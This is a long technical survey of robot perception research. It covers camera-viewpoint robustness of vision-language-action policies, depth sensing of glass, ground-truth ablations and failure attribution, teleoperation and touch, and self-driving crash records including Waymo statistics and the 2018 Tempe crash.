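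Training on varied images can't teach a policy to handle a fault that leaves the images unchanged. Cui and colleagues tested such a fault by rotating every movement command, as happens when a robot's record of its camera's position is wrong. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 67.3% of trials, the version retrained on LIBERO-Plus in 66.3%, and X-VLA in 96.8%. Most policies command a step, such as "2 cm left", so errors can add up. X-VLA commands a destination, so the arm can keep correcting until it gets there. But X-VLA succeeded in only 29.5% of trials when the scene camera moved.

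### Three repairs

*AnyCamVLA* leaves the policy unchanged and modifies its input. A second network takes the current camera images, along with the positions of the current and original cameras, and generates the images the original cameras would have captured. The policy uses these generated images. Generating two images takes about 37 milliseconds, which is fast enough because the policy needs new ones only about ten times a second.

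This raised π0.5's success from 45.0% to 92.5% under large shifts of the scene camera in LIBERO. Heo and colleagues also retrained π0.5 on recordings from 50 camera positions, and that version reached 86.2%. However, success from the original viewpoint declined as retraining went on. When they retrained on a single task, success from new viewpoints fell on the other nine.

The success rate depends heavily on the quality of the drawings. On LIBERO's longest tasks, π0.5 without the repair succeeded in 49.0% of trials when the scene camera was moved. Warping the image as if everything lay flat on the table reduced this to 31.7%. Calculating the new view from perfect depth measurements raised it to 81.1%, and the learned drawings raised it to 88.6%. Before Heo and colleagues adapted the drawing network to simulated images, the success rate with its drawings was only 33.2%, although the network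 needed no such adaptation for the tests on a real robot.

*AnyCamVLA*'s main weakness is that someone has to measure where the cameras are. In a test with hand-held cameras, printed markers on the table let software calculate each camera's position. The network also has to fill in what was out of view. If the mug's handle is behind the teapot, the network can draw a plausible handle on the wrong side.

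CamVLA, the method in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, estimates the camera's position from the image. One part of the network predicts the movement from the camera's point of view, such as "10 cm to the right in this picture". Another part predicts the camera's rotation R and position τ relative to the robot's base. A fixed formula then converts a movement from p₀ to p₁ into the robot's own coordinates:

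(Rp₁ + τ) − (Rp₀ + τ) = R(p₁ − p₀)

The position τ cancels, so only rotation errors matter. At the 15-degree offset, the network misjudged the real camera's position by 27 cm on average, but this had no effect on the movement. Its estimate of the rotation was off by 9.4 degrees, which would put a 10 cm movement about 1.6 cm off target.

In the real-robot test, CamVLA raised π0's success at 15 degrees from 16.0% to 29.3%, and GR00T's from 14.7% to 33.0%. Part of this gain is unrelated to camera movement, since CamVLA also raised π0's success at the original positions from 63.3% to 79.0%. At 15 degrees, π0 kept 25% of its original success rate without CamVLA and 37% with it. CamVLA therefore made π0 less sensitive to camera movement, but the robot still failed in most trials at 15 degrees.

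Better estimates of the camera's position would help only a little. In simulation, Li, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on viewpoints 45 degrees apart and tested it on those in between. It succeeded in 21.2% of trials with its own estimates of the camera's position and 26.3% with the true positions. They attribute most of the remaining failures to how unfamiliar the scene looks from a new angle.

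Cross-view consistency training, the method of Huang, Wei and colleagues, changes only how the policy learns. Each training example contains two pictures of the same moment from different cameras, so the correct movement is the same for both. The policy generates a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in steps. For each pair, training reduces

½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ‖v₁ − v₀‖²

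Here v₀ and v₁ are the adjustments the policy predicts from the two pictures, and u is the correct adjustment from the demonstration. The first part is ordinary training on both pictures. The second adds a penalty if the predictions differ. Both predictions should equal u, so the penalty adds no new goal, but in the final version it makes disagreement between the views count about 2.8 times as much.

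Huang, Wei and colleagues tested each ingredient on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, always without a wrist camera.

| Training of π0.5 | Success with changed cameras |
|---|---|
| Original camera only | 16.8% |
| Public LIBERO-Plus recordings with varied cameras | 74.7% |
| Paired pictures, no extra penalty | 79.8% |
| Paired pictures with the penalty | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pictures | 25.8% |

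Varied pictures account for most of the improvement, and the penalty adds 7.4 points. In the last row, a control, the penalty compared pictures of different moments, which pushed the policy towards making the same movement in every situation. Performance collapsed, which shows that the penalty helps by matching views of the same moment, not through a general smoothing effect.

The researchers used three synchronised cameras to film demonstrations on a real robot, then tested the policy from three new camera positions. The penalty raised total successes from 48 to 67 out of 90.

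| Task, from new camera positions | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop lid | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Put a battery in a box | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Take headphones off a stand | 5 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The two versions did about equally well from the camera positions used in training, with 80 and 79 successes out of 90. The headphone result is encouraging but imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 7% to 34% without the penalty and 30% to 64% with it.

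The method needs footage of the same moment from two or more cameras, which most existing robot datasets don't have. When Huang, Wei and colleagues left some camera positions out of the simulated training data, the penalty helped the policy handle new distances and new positions around the table, but made it worse at a new camera height.

These three sets of results don't establish which repair is best, because the researchers moved the cameras by different amounts and only Heo and colleagues kept the wrist camera.

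### Explicit 3D structure or end-to-end learning

These repairs bear on a dispute about whether robots need an explicit description of space. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT wrote a 2026 blog post called *The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision*. The title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes Sitzmann's prediction that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". Sitzmann criticises his field for still building separate models for tasks such as segmentation and 3D reconstruction. He thinks world models, which learn from video to predict how a scene will change, can skip these intermediate steps.

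Sitzmann concedes that much is missing from world models. They output pixels, and researchers are still working out how to turn those into robot movements. The models also fail to retain what is out of view, so in a simulated game world a player can turn away from a mountain and turn back to find it gone. Sitzmann thinks new architectures can give a model a lasting internal map of the world, which would presumably be learned rather than programmed.

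*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a vision laboratory at Brown University, objects to treating 3D structure as a human invention. Unlike grammar rules, which are a theory people made up about language, the distance to a mug is a physical quantity that anyone can measure. Doctors treat a CT scan as raw data, although a computer reconstructs it from X-rays, and the reply argues for treating 3D reconstructions of ordinary scenes the same way. A network could then learn from them using any amount of computing power, which is consistent with Sutton's lesson.

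The reply also argues that networks may learn more per example from 3D data than from images. Networks that reconstruct 3D scenes have trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points, while image generators have trained on billions of pictures. This is weak evidence because the networks do different jobs. As the reply acknowledges, the reconstruction networks also benefited from earlier training on ordinary images.

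The camera experiments partly support both sides. In Sitzmann's favour, cross-view training made π0.5 much more robust without giving the finished policy any depth, camera position or 3D model. The views that *AnyCamVLA* learned to draw also worked better than views calculated from perfect depth. Explicit geometry can also introduce weaknesses. Heo and colleagues tested GeoAware-VLA, a policy whose encoder learned to reconstruct 3D scenes. It succeeded in 86.1% of trials when the scene camera moved, but in only 5.2% of trials on the longest tasks when the wrist camera moved. They suspect that its spatial representation had become tied to the wrist camera.

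Two of the three repairs support the Brown reply because they use camera geometry explicitly. CamVLA learns to estimate the camera's rotation but applies it with a hand-written formula. *AnyCamVLA* needs measured camera positions but no new robot demonstrations. The policy could in principle learn the same relationship from enough varied recordings, but those are expensive, and a rotation formula works at every angle without them.

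So explicit 3D structure doesn't seem necessary for handling a moved camera, but it is currently an efficient way to do so. This is compatible with Sitzmann's prediction about what will happen as data and computing power grow. None of these experiments used enough data to test that prediction.

In its reply, Brown University concedes that Sitzmann may be right about navigation and simple picking and placing. Its strongest claim is that ordinary video doesn't record enough about contact to teach a robot to use its hands as well as a great ape. Huang, Wei and colleagues' results on the headphone task fit this claim. Even with the consistency penalty, the robot failed in 16 of 30 trials, mostly just before contact, when the thin headband was hidden from the camera and a small error in the approach spoiled the grasp. They suggest combining their method with depth or touch sensing, but haven't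 yet tested whether this would prevent those failures.

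## Experiments that locate the failure: sensor, interpretation or action

When a gripper closes beside a pair of headphones, the depth camera may have returned a wrong distance, the software may have misread a good image, or the arm may have missed a target that the software had located correctly. Researchers can tell these causes apart by replacing one part of the system and leaving the rest alone. They have replaced the sensor's depth readings, the software's description of the scene, and even the policy, with a person controlling the robot in its place.

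### How depth cameras measure distance

A stereo camera finds distance by matching points between two images, so it needs light and visible texture. A projected-pattern camera replaces one of the two cameras with an infrared projector that casts a known pattern. As *Modelling depth for nonparametric foreground segmentation using RGBD devices* (2016) explains, software compares the infrared image with a stored image of the same pattern on a flat surface. If that surface was at distance Z₀, a patch at distance Z appears shifted by

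fB(1/Z − 1/Z₀)

pixels, where f is the focal length and B the distance between projector and camera. With f = 600 pixels, B = 5 cm and Z₀ = 1 m, the pattern on a mug half a metre away shifts by 30 pixels. The projector supplies its own light and texture, so this works on a blank wall in the dark.

A time-of-flight camera measures how long infrared light takes to reach a surface and return. The distance is half that time multiplied by the speed of light c. One centimetre changes the time by only 67 trillionths of a second, which is hard to measure directly. Many of these cameras therefore make the light brighten and dim at a steady frequency m and measure how far the returning wave lags, as an angle φ:

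Z = cφ/(4πm)

At 20 million cycles per second, a lag of a quarter of a cycle means a distance of 1.9 m.

*Structure-From-Motion and RGBD Depth Fusion* (2021) describes where projected patterns fail, and *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019) does the same for time-of-flight cameras. The table adds ordinary stereo for comparison.

| Condition | Stereo | Projected pattern | Time of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
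| Clear glass | Matches the background behind the glass | Pattern passes through or bends | Light returns by several paths |
| Mirror | Measures the reflected scene | Pattern bounces away from the camera | Light takes a longer path |
| Plain black surface | Little texture to match | Pattern too faint | Too little light returns |
| Strong sunlight | Usually works, apart from glare | Sun's infrared drowns the pattern | Sun's infrared adds noise |
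| Darkness | Fails | Works | Works |

A missing reading is often less dangerous than a wrong one. If a glass stands in front of a wall, the camera may measure the distance to the wall, and the robot's software will treat the glass as empty space. Time-of-flight cameras also produce "flying pixels" at edges. If light from a mug and from the wall behind it reaches the same pixel, the camera can record a point in the air between them.

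*Kinect Range Sensing* (2015) compared two versions of Microsoft's Kinect camera. Above a certain level of background light, the projected-pattern version could not measure depth at any pixel. The time-of-flight version still measured depth at every pixel in up to ten times as much light, but the limit on its random error rose from 11 mm to 30 mm. A robot that works in bright sunlight may therefore need a different sensor from one that works in dim light.

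### Repairing the depth of glass

*ClearGrasp* (2019) introduced a method for estimating the depth of transparent objects, which many later researchers used as a baseline. A neural network marks the transparent pixels in the colour image, and the program deletes the sensor's depth readings at those pixels. Keeping those readings made the final error significantly larger. The program then estimates the slope of the glass and the position of its edges, including the line where it touches the table. Glass and table are at the same distance along that line, so the program can fill in the missing depths starting from a good reading of the table.

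On ClearGrasp's real test images, the typical error is 5.4 cm for ClearGrasp's own method and 4.3 cm for *TransGraspNet* (2026). TransGraspNet's robot succeeded in 91 of 100 grasps in its own tests, which included some ordinary objects, even though a 4.3 cm error sounds too large for grasping. Errors on a dataset are evidently a poor guide to grasping in a different set-up. *TransDiff* (2025) measured how much the sensor still contributes. Its error on ClearGrasp's data was 3.2 cm when it refined the sensor's depth and 24.6 cm when it used only the colour image. This fits the theory, since a single image doesn't determine the size of a scene.

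Grasping tests give more direct evidence. *HDCNet* (2025) tested grasping on nine transparent or reflective objects, five times each, and *DistillGrasp* (2024) on eight pieces of glassware, ten times each. *ASGrasp* (2024) cleared groups of transparent objects. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) included a clear cup and a clear storage box, with 20 attempts at each.

| Objects | Success with raw depth | Success with repaired depth |
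|---|---|---|
| Nine transparent or reflective objects | 15.6% | 75.6% |
| Eight pieces of glassware | 36% | 84% |
| Groups of transparent objects | 7.7% | Over 90% |
| Clear cup | 60% | 80% |
| Clear storage box | No grasp possible | 50% |

The arm and the objects were the same in both columns, so wrong depth must have caused most of the failures with raw readings. But the researchers chose objects that depth cameras measure badly, so these tests can't show how often bad depth makes a grasp fail in an ordinary kitchen.

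Harder tasks need more accurate depth estimates. In *A4T* (2022), a robot that used ClearGrasp's depth estimates picked up transparent objects in 82.5% of attempts but poured successfully in only 15%. ClearGrasp's errors were at least five times as large inside the containers as on the outer walls, and pouring depends on the opening, while grasping needs only the outer wall. A method that reconstructed the insides better raised the success rate for pouring to 80%, and for stacking from 57.5% to 87.5%.

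*MG-Grasp* (2026) avoids the depth sensor altogether and reconstructs the scene from a few colour images. It succeeded in 35 of 40 grasps of ordinary objects but only 11 of 20 grasps of transparent ones, so a learned method can still fail on the kinds of object that depth sensors misread. *MIR-Depth* (2026) found that two earlier depth-repair models assigned the background's distance to the inside of hollow glass, so the planner chose grasps that would hit the table.

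### Giving the robot correct information

Replacing the depth map tests only the sensor's contribution. To test the interpretation as well, researchers give a simulated robot ground-truth perception and measure how much more often it succeeds.

*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) tested how much object recognition limited a simulated wheeled robot that had to find an object in an unfamiliar home, pick it up and put it on a named piece of furniture. The simulator marked which pixels belonged to which object in one condition, and a pretrained detector called DETIC did so from the images in the other. Using learned skills for moving and placing, the robot completed 14.8% of tasks with the simulator's correct markings and 0.4% with DETIC's.

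Correct markings made success 37 times as likely, but the robot still failed 85% of the time. The results by stage explain why.

| Stage completed | True markings | DETIC |
|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 66.6% | 21.7% |
| Picked it up | 61.1% | 10.2% |
| Found the destination | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Placed the object | 14.8% | 0.4% |

Even with true markings, the robot placed the object in only 29% of the runs in which it reached the destination, so better segmentation could not fix that. The comparison also exaggerates DETIC's faults, because Yenamandra and colleagues trained the skills on true markings. DETIC's errors were therefore absent from their training data, a case of distribution shift. When both used DETIC, a hand-written navigation program found the object more often than the learned one, although it did worse with true markings. Yenamandra and colleagues attribute its advantage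 with DETIC to its map, which combined many noisy detections.

In a real apartment, the learned version completed 4 of 20 tasks. After the public competition that followed, *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) still identified recognising arbitrary objects as the main bottleneck. Every team spent time working around the vision models' errors.

Newer systems start from higher success rates. *OA-WAM* (2026) tested a policy under the same seven kinds of change as LIBERO-Plus. Training and testing it with true object poses raised success only from 90.5% to 93.1%. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) reports a larger effect for moving objects. The robot failed in 50 of 300 scenes with its own vision, in 23 when the simulator supplied the object's true speed, and in 18 when the simulator also supplied true images. Estimating speed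 was therefore the main visual problem, although the vision software had no special training for the task.

*RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 90 simulated puzzles with tight clearances, such as separating interlocked parts. The models wrote programs to control the robot. GPT-6 Astra solved 86% of the puzzles with full access to the simulator and 43% using the robot's own sensors. Full access also let the model reset the scene and try again, so the gap isn't all due to vision.

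To separate these advantages, Wang and colleagues took 15 puzzles that the model had solved with full access but failed without it, and ran each puzzle three times in every condition.

| Information added to the robot's sensors | Runs solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| True poses | 13 |
| True shapes | 17 |
| True poses and shapes | 27 |
| Resets only | 19 |

Supplying poses and shapes together added 16 successes, twice the total gain from supplying each alone. To pass one part through another, the robot needs to know both where the gap is and how wide it is. The size of the extra benefit from combining them is uncertain, with a standard error of about half its value. Wang and colleagues also chose only puzzles that the model had solved with full access and failed without it, which made a large gain more likely than it would be across all 90.

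Here is how much of the failure rate correct information removed in each study.

| Test | Own perception | Correct information | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects around homes | 0.4% | 14.8% | 14% |
| 15 selected puzzles | 24% | 60% | 47% |
| Handling moving objects | 83.3% | 94.0% | 64% |
| LIBERO-Plus-style changes | 90.5% | 93.1% | 27% |

The household robot had the worst vision results, but it also placed objects so badly that correcting its vision turned few failed tasks into successes. These percentages therefore don't measure how good each vision system was.

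A robot can also fail with correct information if the rest of its system can't use it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote and revised robot programs. One experiment gave the programs the exact shape of a wrench, but they hung it up in fewer than 10% of trials. A ground-truth test therefore measures the benefit of better perception for one particular robot, and a robot with a better planner might benefit much more.

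### Dividing up the failures

Researchers can't give a real robot a perfect description of a home, so they usually inspect each failure and assign it a cause. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot that combined pretrained networks for finding and grasping objects in 171 trials across ten homes. The robot succeeded in 58.5% of trials in the homes as they were, and in 82.4% after the researchers removed clutter and awkward objects.

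The three most common causes of failure were retrieving the wrong object from the robot's map (9.3% of trials), choosing a bad grasp (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%). Some retrieval errors depended on small differences in wording. The robot found a "grey eyeglass box" but not a "grey eye glass box". The remaining failures had many smaller causes, so no single repair would have made this robot reliable.

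*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the failures of a robot that takes one stereo picture, builds a 3D model of the scene, plans all its movements and carries them out without looking again. The robot failed in 55 of 173 trials.

| Cause | Failures | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or unstable grasp | 31 | 17.9% |
| Wrong 3D shape | 13 | 7.5% |
| Wrong object detection | 6 | 3.5% |
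| No plan found in time | 5 | 2.9% |
| Total | 55 | 31.8% |

If only wrong shapes and detections count as vision failures, vision caused 19 of the 55 failures, or 35%. But the network that proposes grasps works from the depth map, so some of the 31 bad grasps may also have started with a visual error. If all of them did, vision's share would be 50 of 55, or 91%. The published counts don't show where between these two figures the true share lies.

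One error can also hide another. If Shen and colleagues fixed all 19 shape and detection errors, those trials could still fail at the grasp. Of the 149 trials that had no shape, detection or planning error, 31 (21%) failed at the grasp. If the same rate applied to the 19 repaired trials, about 4 would still fail. That would give 133 successes (77%), rather than the 137 (79%) obtained by adding all 19 to the original 118.

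The RoboARC puzzles show the opposite effect, in which fixing two problems together gains more than the sum of fixing each alone. Fixing poses adds 2 successes if done first but 10 if done after shapes, and fixing shapes adds 6 if done first but 14 if done after poses. Neither order gives the "real" share of failures due to poses. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) allows for such overlap by assigning up to two root causes to each of its 4,772 analysed failures, so its percentages can total more than 100.

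Failure labels can also miss the earlier error that caused a failure. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues labelled only 5% of failed attempts that used the robot's own sensors as perception errors, compared with 38% for execution and 25% for planning. They recorded each error where it became visible, so a misjudged shape that led to a collision counted as a planning error. They also compared the models' estimates with the simulator's values. In a typical trial, the best position estimate was off by 1.5 mm, but the best estimate of a part's extent was off by 13.9 mm on its worst side, far too much for a gap of a few millimetres. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence that vision was good enough.

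Chen and colleagues found a similar delay in the wrench task. The robot missed at the final reach because of an earlier wrong estimate of the ring on the wrench. The model kept rewriting the final-reach part of the program, and the success rate was only 7%. When the model received a report on each step, including the vision step's output, success rose to 90%.

An end-to-end policy has no separate vision step to report on. Xiang (2026), in *From Modular Robotics Pipelines to Vision-Language-Action Systems*, writes that a failure can leave its builder unsure whether to collect more data or change the model. But he also says these policies recover better from failure. In one of Shen and colleagues' comparisons, the end-to-end policy π0.5 moved red cubes to a plate in all five trials. Their own robot couldn't retry a slipped grasp, so it succeeded only once.

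### A person at the controls

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, argues that better control matters more than better hardware. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), he says that existing robots are "incredibly capable" when a person operates them remotely. If a person can do a job using only the robot's cameras and arms, that equipment must be good enough, so when a policy fails at the same job with it, the policy must be at fault.

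This is a sound argument about hardware, but it doesn't show that the policy sees well. A human operator also understands the scene in ways the policy may not. An operator who sees a handle half hidden behind a teapot knows roughly where the rest of it is, expects a full mug to be heavy, and notices when a grasp is slipping. If the operator stands beside the robot and watches it directly, the comparison also doesn't test the robot's cameras.

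Human operators don't always clearly outperform trained policies. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators controlling a humanoid robot put a bottle in a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two policies trained on recordings of those attempts succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20, so there was no clear gap to explain on this short, familiar task.

In *SLIM* (2025), people controlling a four-legged robot with an arm were slower and less accurate than its learned policy. They sometimes misjudged the distance to a cube because they had only one camera view, and they also had trouble coordinating the arm with the legs. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), operators working through a camera interface mostly failed without help because they couldn't judge depth well enough. All their attempts succeeded when software prevented collisions and guided the gripper towards the target. A person's failure can therefore come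 from the interface, and it doesn't prove that the task is impossible with those sensors.

Remote control can also be slow. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) tested several control systems, which took an average of 157 to 234 seconds to fold a towel. The fastest system succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. Tedrake's argument works well for judging whether a robot can do a task at all, but less well for judging whether it can do the task at a useful speed.

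A person and a VLA sharing control can do better than either alone. In the user study of *SAPS* (2026), success was significantly higher when people shared control with a pretrained VLA than when the VLA acted alone, and on the real robot it was also higher than when the person acted alone. The VLA evidently contributed some skill in moving the arm that the operators lacked, because adding it should not have helped if the person's advantage were simply better vision.

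### Is touch the missing sense?

Several roboticists who spoke to Quanta think the main gap is now force control. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT says that robots have to "master physics" to work like people. Robot arms are heavy and stiff, so a small position error can crush a delicate object. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, points out that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to learn force control. For example, a video of a hand opening a jar doesn't record how hard the hand twisted.

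The classical remedy is to make the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target. If k is the spring's stiffness and x the distance between the gripper and its target, the force is

F = kx

If the vision software places a table 5 mm too low, the gripper tries to go 5 mm into it. An arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre then presses with 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg. An arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses with 1 newton. The visual error is the same, but only the stiff arm is likely to break a glass. Choosing the stiffness is difficult because a very soft arm can't push a tight drawer shut. Kuindersma says the classical methods require a lot of knowledge about the robot and the task.

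Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, agrees that VLAs mostly learn to move between positions. She says her team has been "surprised" by how much they can do without any other sensing. The bottle results and π0.5's success with the red cubes support her view, since a policy can often detect a slip visually and try again. Robots can also avoid large forces by moving slowly. Kuindersma accepts that some useful tasks don't require force control, but he doesn't think position control alone will ever produce useful autonomous humanoids. Parada also expects that even vast amounts of position data would probably not be enough.

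Experiments give some support to the case for touch. In one, operators rolled a peg with a robot hand, with or without a device that let them feel where it made contact. *The Missing Touch* (2026) then trained a version of π0.5 on each set of demonstrations. The version trained on demonstrations with touch feedback needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times (92%), and the other needed 19 (63%). The difference is large, but with so few attempts it could be due to chance. The benefit may also have come from better demonstrations, since the device gave feedback to the operators. The experiment doesn't measure what a policy would gain from its own sense of touch.

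In other studies, robots failed while in contact with objects. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), a camera-based policy learned to use a hammer from 50 demonstrations and failed only while driving the nail, when it had to keep applying force. In *SimToolReal* (2026), where a robot hand used tools such as screwdrivers and brushes, losing track of the tool's pose caused 43.7% of failures. The hand often hid small tools from the camera. Dropping the tool caused 34.5% of failures, and failing to turn it far enough caused 18.2%. Touch might help with all three problems, because fingers can feel a handle that the camera can't see.

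Good touch sensors already exist, at least for fingertips. According to Communications of the ACM, the best can measure small forces with a typical error of about 0.026 newtons, while a person pressing with 1 newton can just notice a change of about 0.16 newtons. But robots can't yet combine such detail across a whole hand, which people can do. Scientific American gives the example of finding a shirt by feel in a packed gym bag, where a camera would be of little use.

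The claim that vision is no longer the main obstacle is plausible for picking up ordinary, solid objects in plain view. It is much less convincing for glass, moving objects and parts with tight clearances, where better scene information removed a large share of the failures. It also doesn't fit the robot hand that used tools, which failed most often because it lost track of the tool's pose. The two explanations overlap, because a robot that could feel contact and yield to it would tolerate larger visual errors, and one that measured shapes perfectly would need to correct itself by touch less often. To separate them, researchers would have to test the same policy on the same tasks under four conditions: unchanged, with correct scene information, with touch, and with both.

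## Road records: crashes, recalls and investigations of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide the largest public record of how learned perception performs in real use. A test of a household robot might include 200 trials, while driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles. Their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

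A typical driverless car carries cameras, radar and lidar. Neural networks find vehicles, people, cones and traffic lights in the camera images. Lidar adds measured points on the surfaces around the car, and radar adds distances and speeds. The software combines these data into a list of objects, each with a label, a position, a size and a velocity. Several times a second it matches new detections to the objects already on the list, much as Dickmanns's van predicted where a painted line would appear next. It also keeps an overhead map of free space. If a lidar pulse returns from a wall 30 m away, the beam's path to the wall was empty at that moment, and the space behind the wall is unknown.

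The software then predicts where each object will go. The simplest rule is

future position = present position + velocity × time

A pedestrian 6 m to the side of the car's path who walks towards it at 1.4 m per second will enter the path in about 4.3 seconds. If the software has lost her velocity and assumes she is standing still, it will predict that she stays out of the path.

A camera-only car has to work out distances and free space from images, using learned cues, overlapping views and its own movement. Tesla sells the best-known system of this kind, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. As with ALVINN, a person must watch the road and be ready to take over, so FSD's crash record depends on the driver's attention as well as the software.

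### Crash rates with and without a driver

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
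|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo or baseline vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

To build the baseline, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, and the second rate is the fair comparison for a single Waymo car. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Finally, they raised the human injury rate because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage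 would still be 74%, down from 82%.

Serious crashes are the most important and the rarest. Human drivers have one about every 4.8 million miles on these roads, so a fleet with no serious crashes would have to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human baseline. If the baseline is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Test tracks and simulators can't provide this kind of evidence, because nobody knows in advance which rare situations to include.

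The types of crash give some indication of what the cars do well. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against about 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. In some of these, another driver hits the Waymo car from behind, which better perception often can't prevent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles, introduced this division of crashes into 11 types.

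Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that self-driving car companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%.

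The two studies found similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. Their results differ much more for individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's adjustment for busy districts raises the human crash rate used for comparison. An overall reduction is therefore well supported, but its exact size depends on the choice of baseline.

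Both baselines include drunk and drowsy drivers, so neither study shows that a Waymo car is safer than an attentive, sober person. Waymo's comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers get little snow. No comparison is possible for other driverless fleets, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

### Tempe, 2018

Investigations of individual crashes can explain causes that crash rates don't. The best-documented crash is the one that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit her at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her.

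At about 44 mph, a car travels more than 100 m in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road can stop it in about 28 m. The car had plenty of room to stop, but the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that its software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
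| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it could not calculate her velocity and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to calculate a velocity, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it detected her moving steadily across the road for over four seconds without predicting that she would continue.

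The software could have predicted the collision if it had kept the measured positions, ignored the wrong label and applied the simple rule above. The failure was in how the software connected recognition to prediction, which a benchmark that scores each image separately would miss.

Uber's designers had also programmed the software not to brake hard if braking could only reduce the impact of a collision, not prevent it. In that case the software relied on the operator in the driver's seat. The designers had added a one-second pause before emergency action to guard against false alarms. With 1.2 seconds left, immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to a little under 20 mph, assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s². The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was switched off during Uber's tests. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before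 impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for removing the second person from its test cars.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns conditions in which the cameras themselves may fail, unlike the Tempe crash, where the sensors detected the pedestrian. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before it closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more incidents for review.

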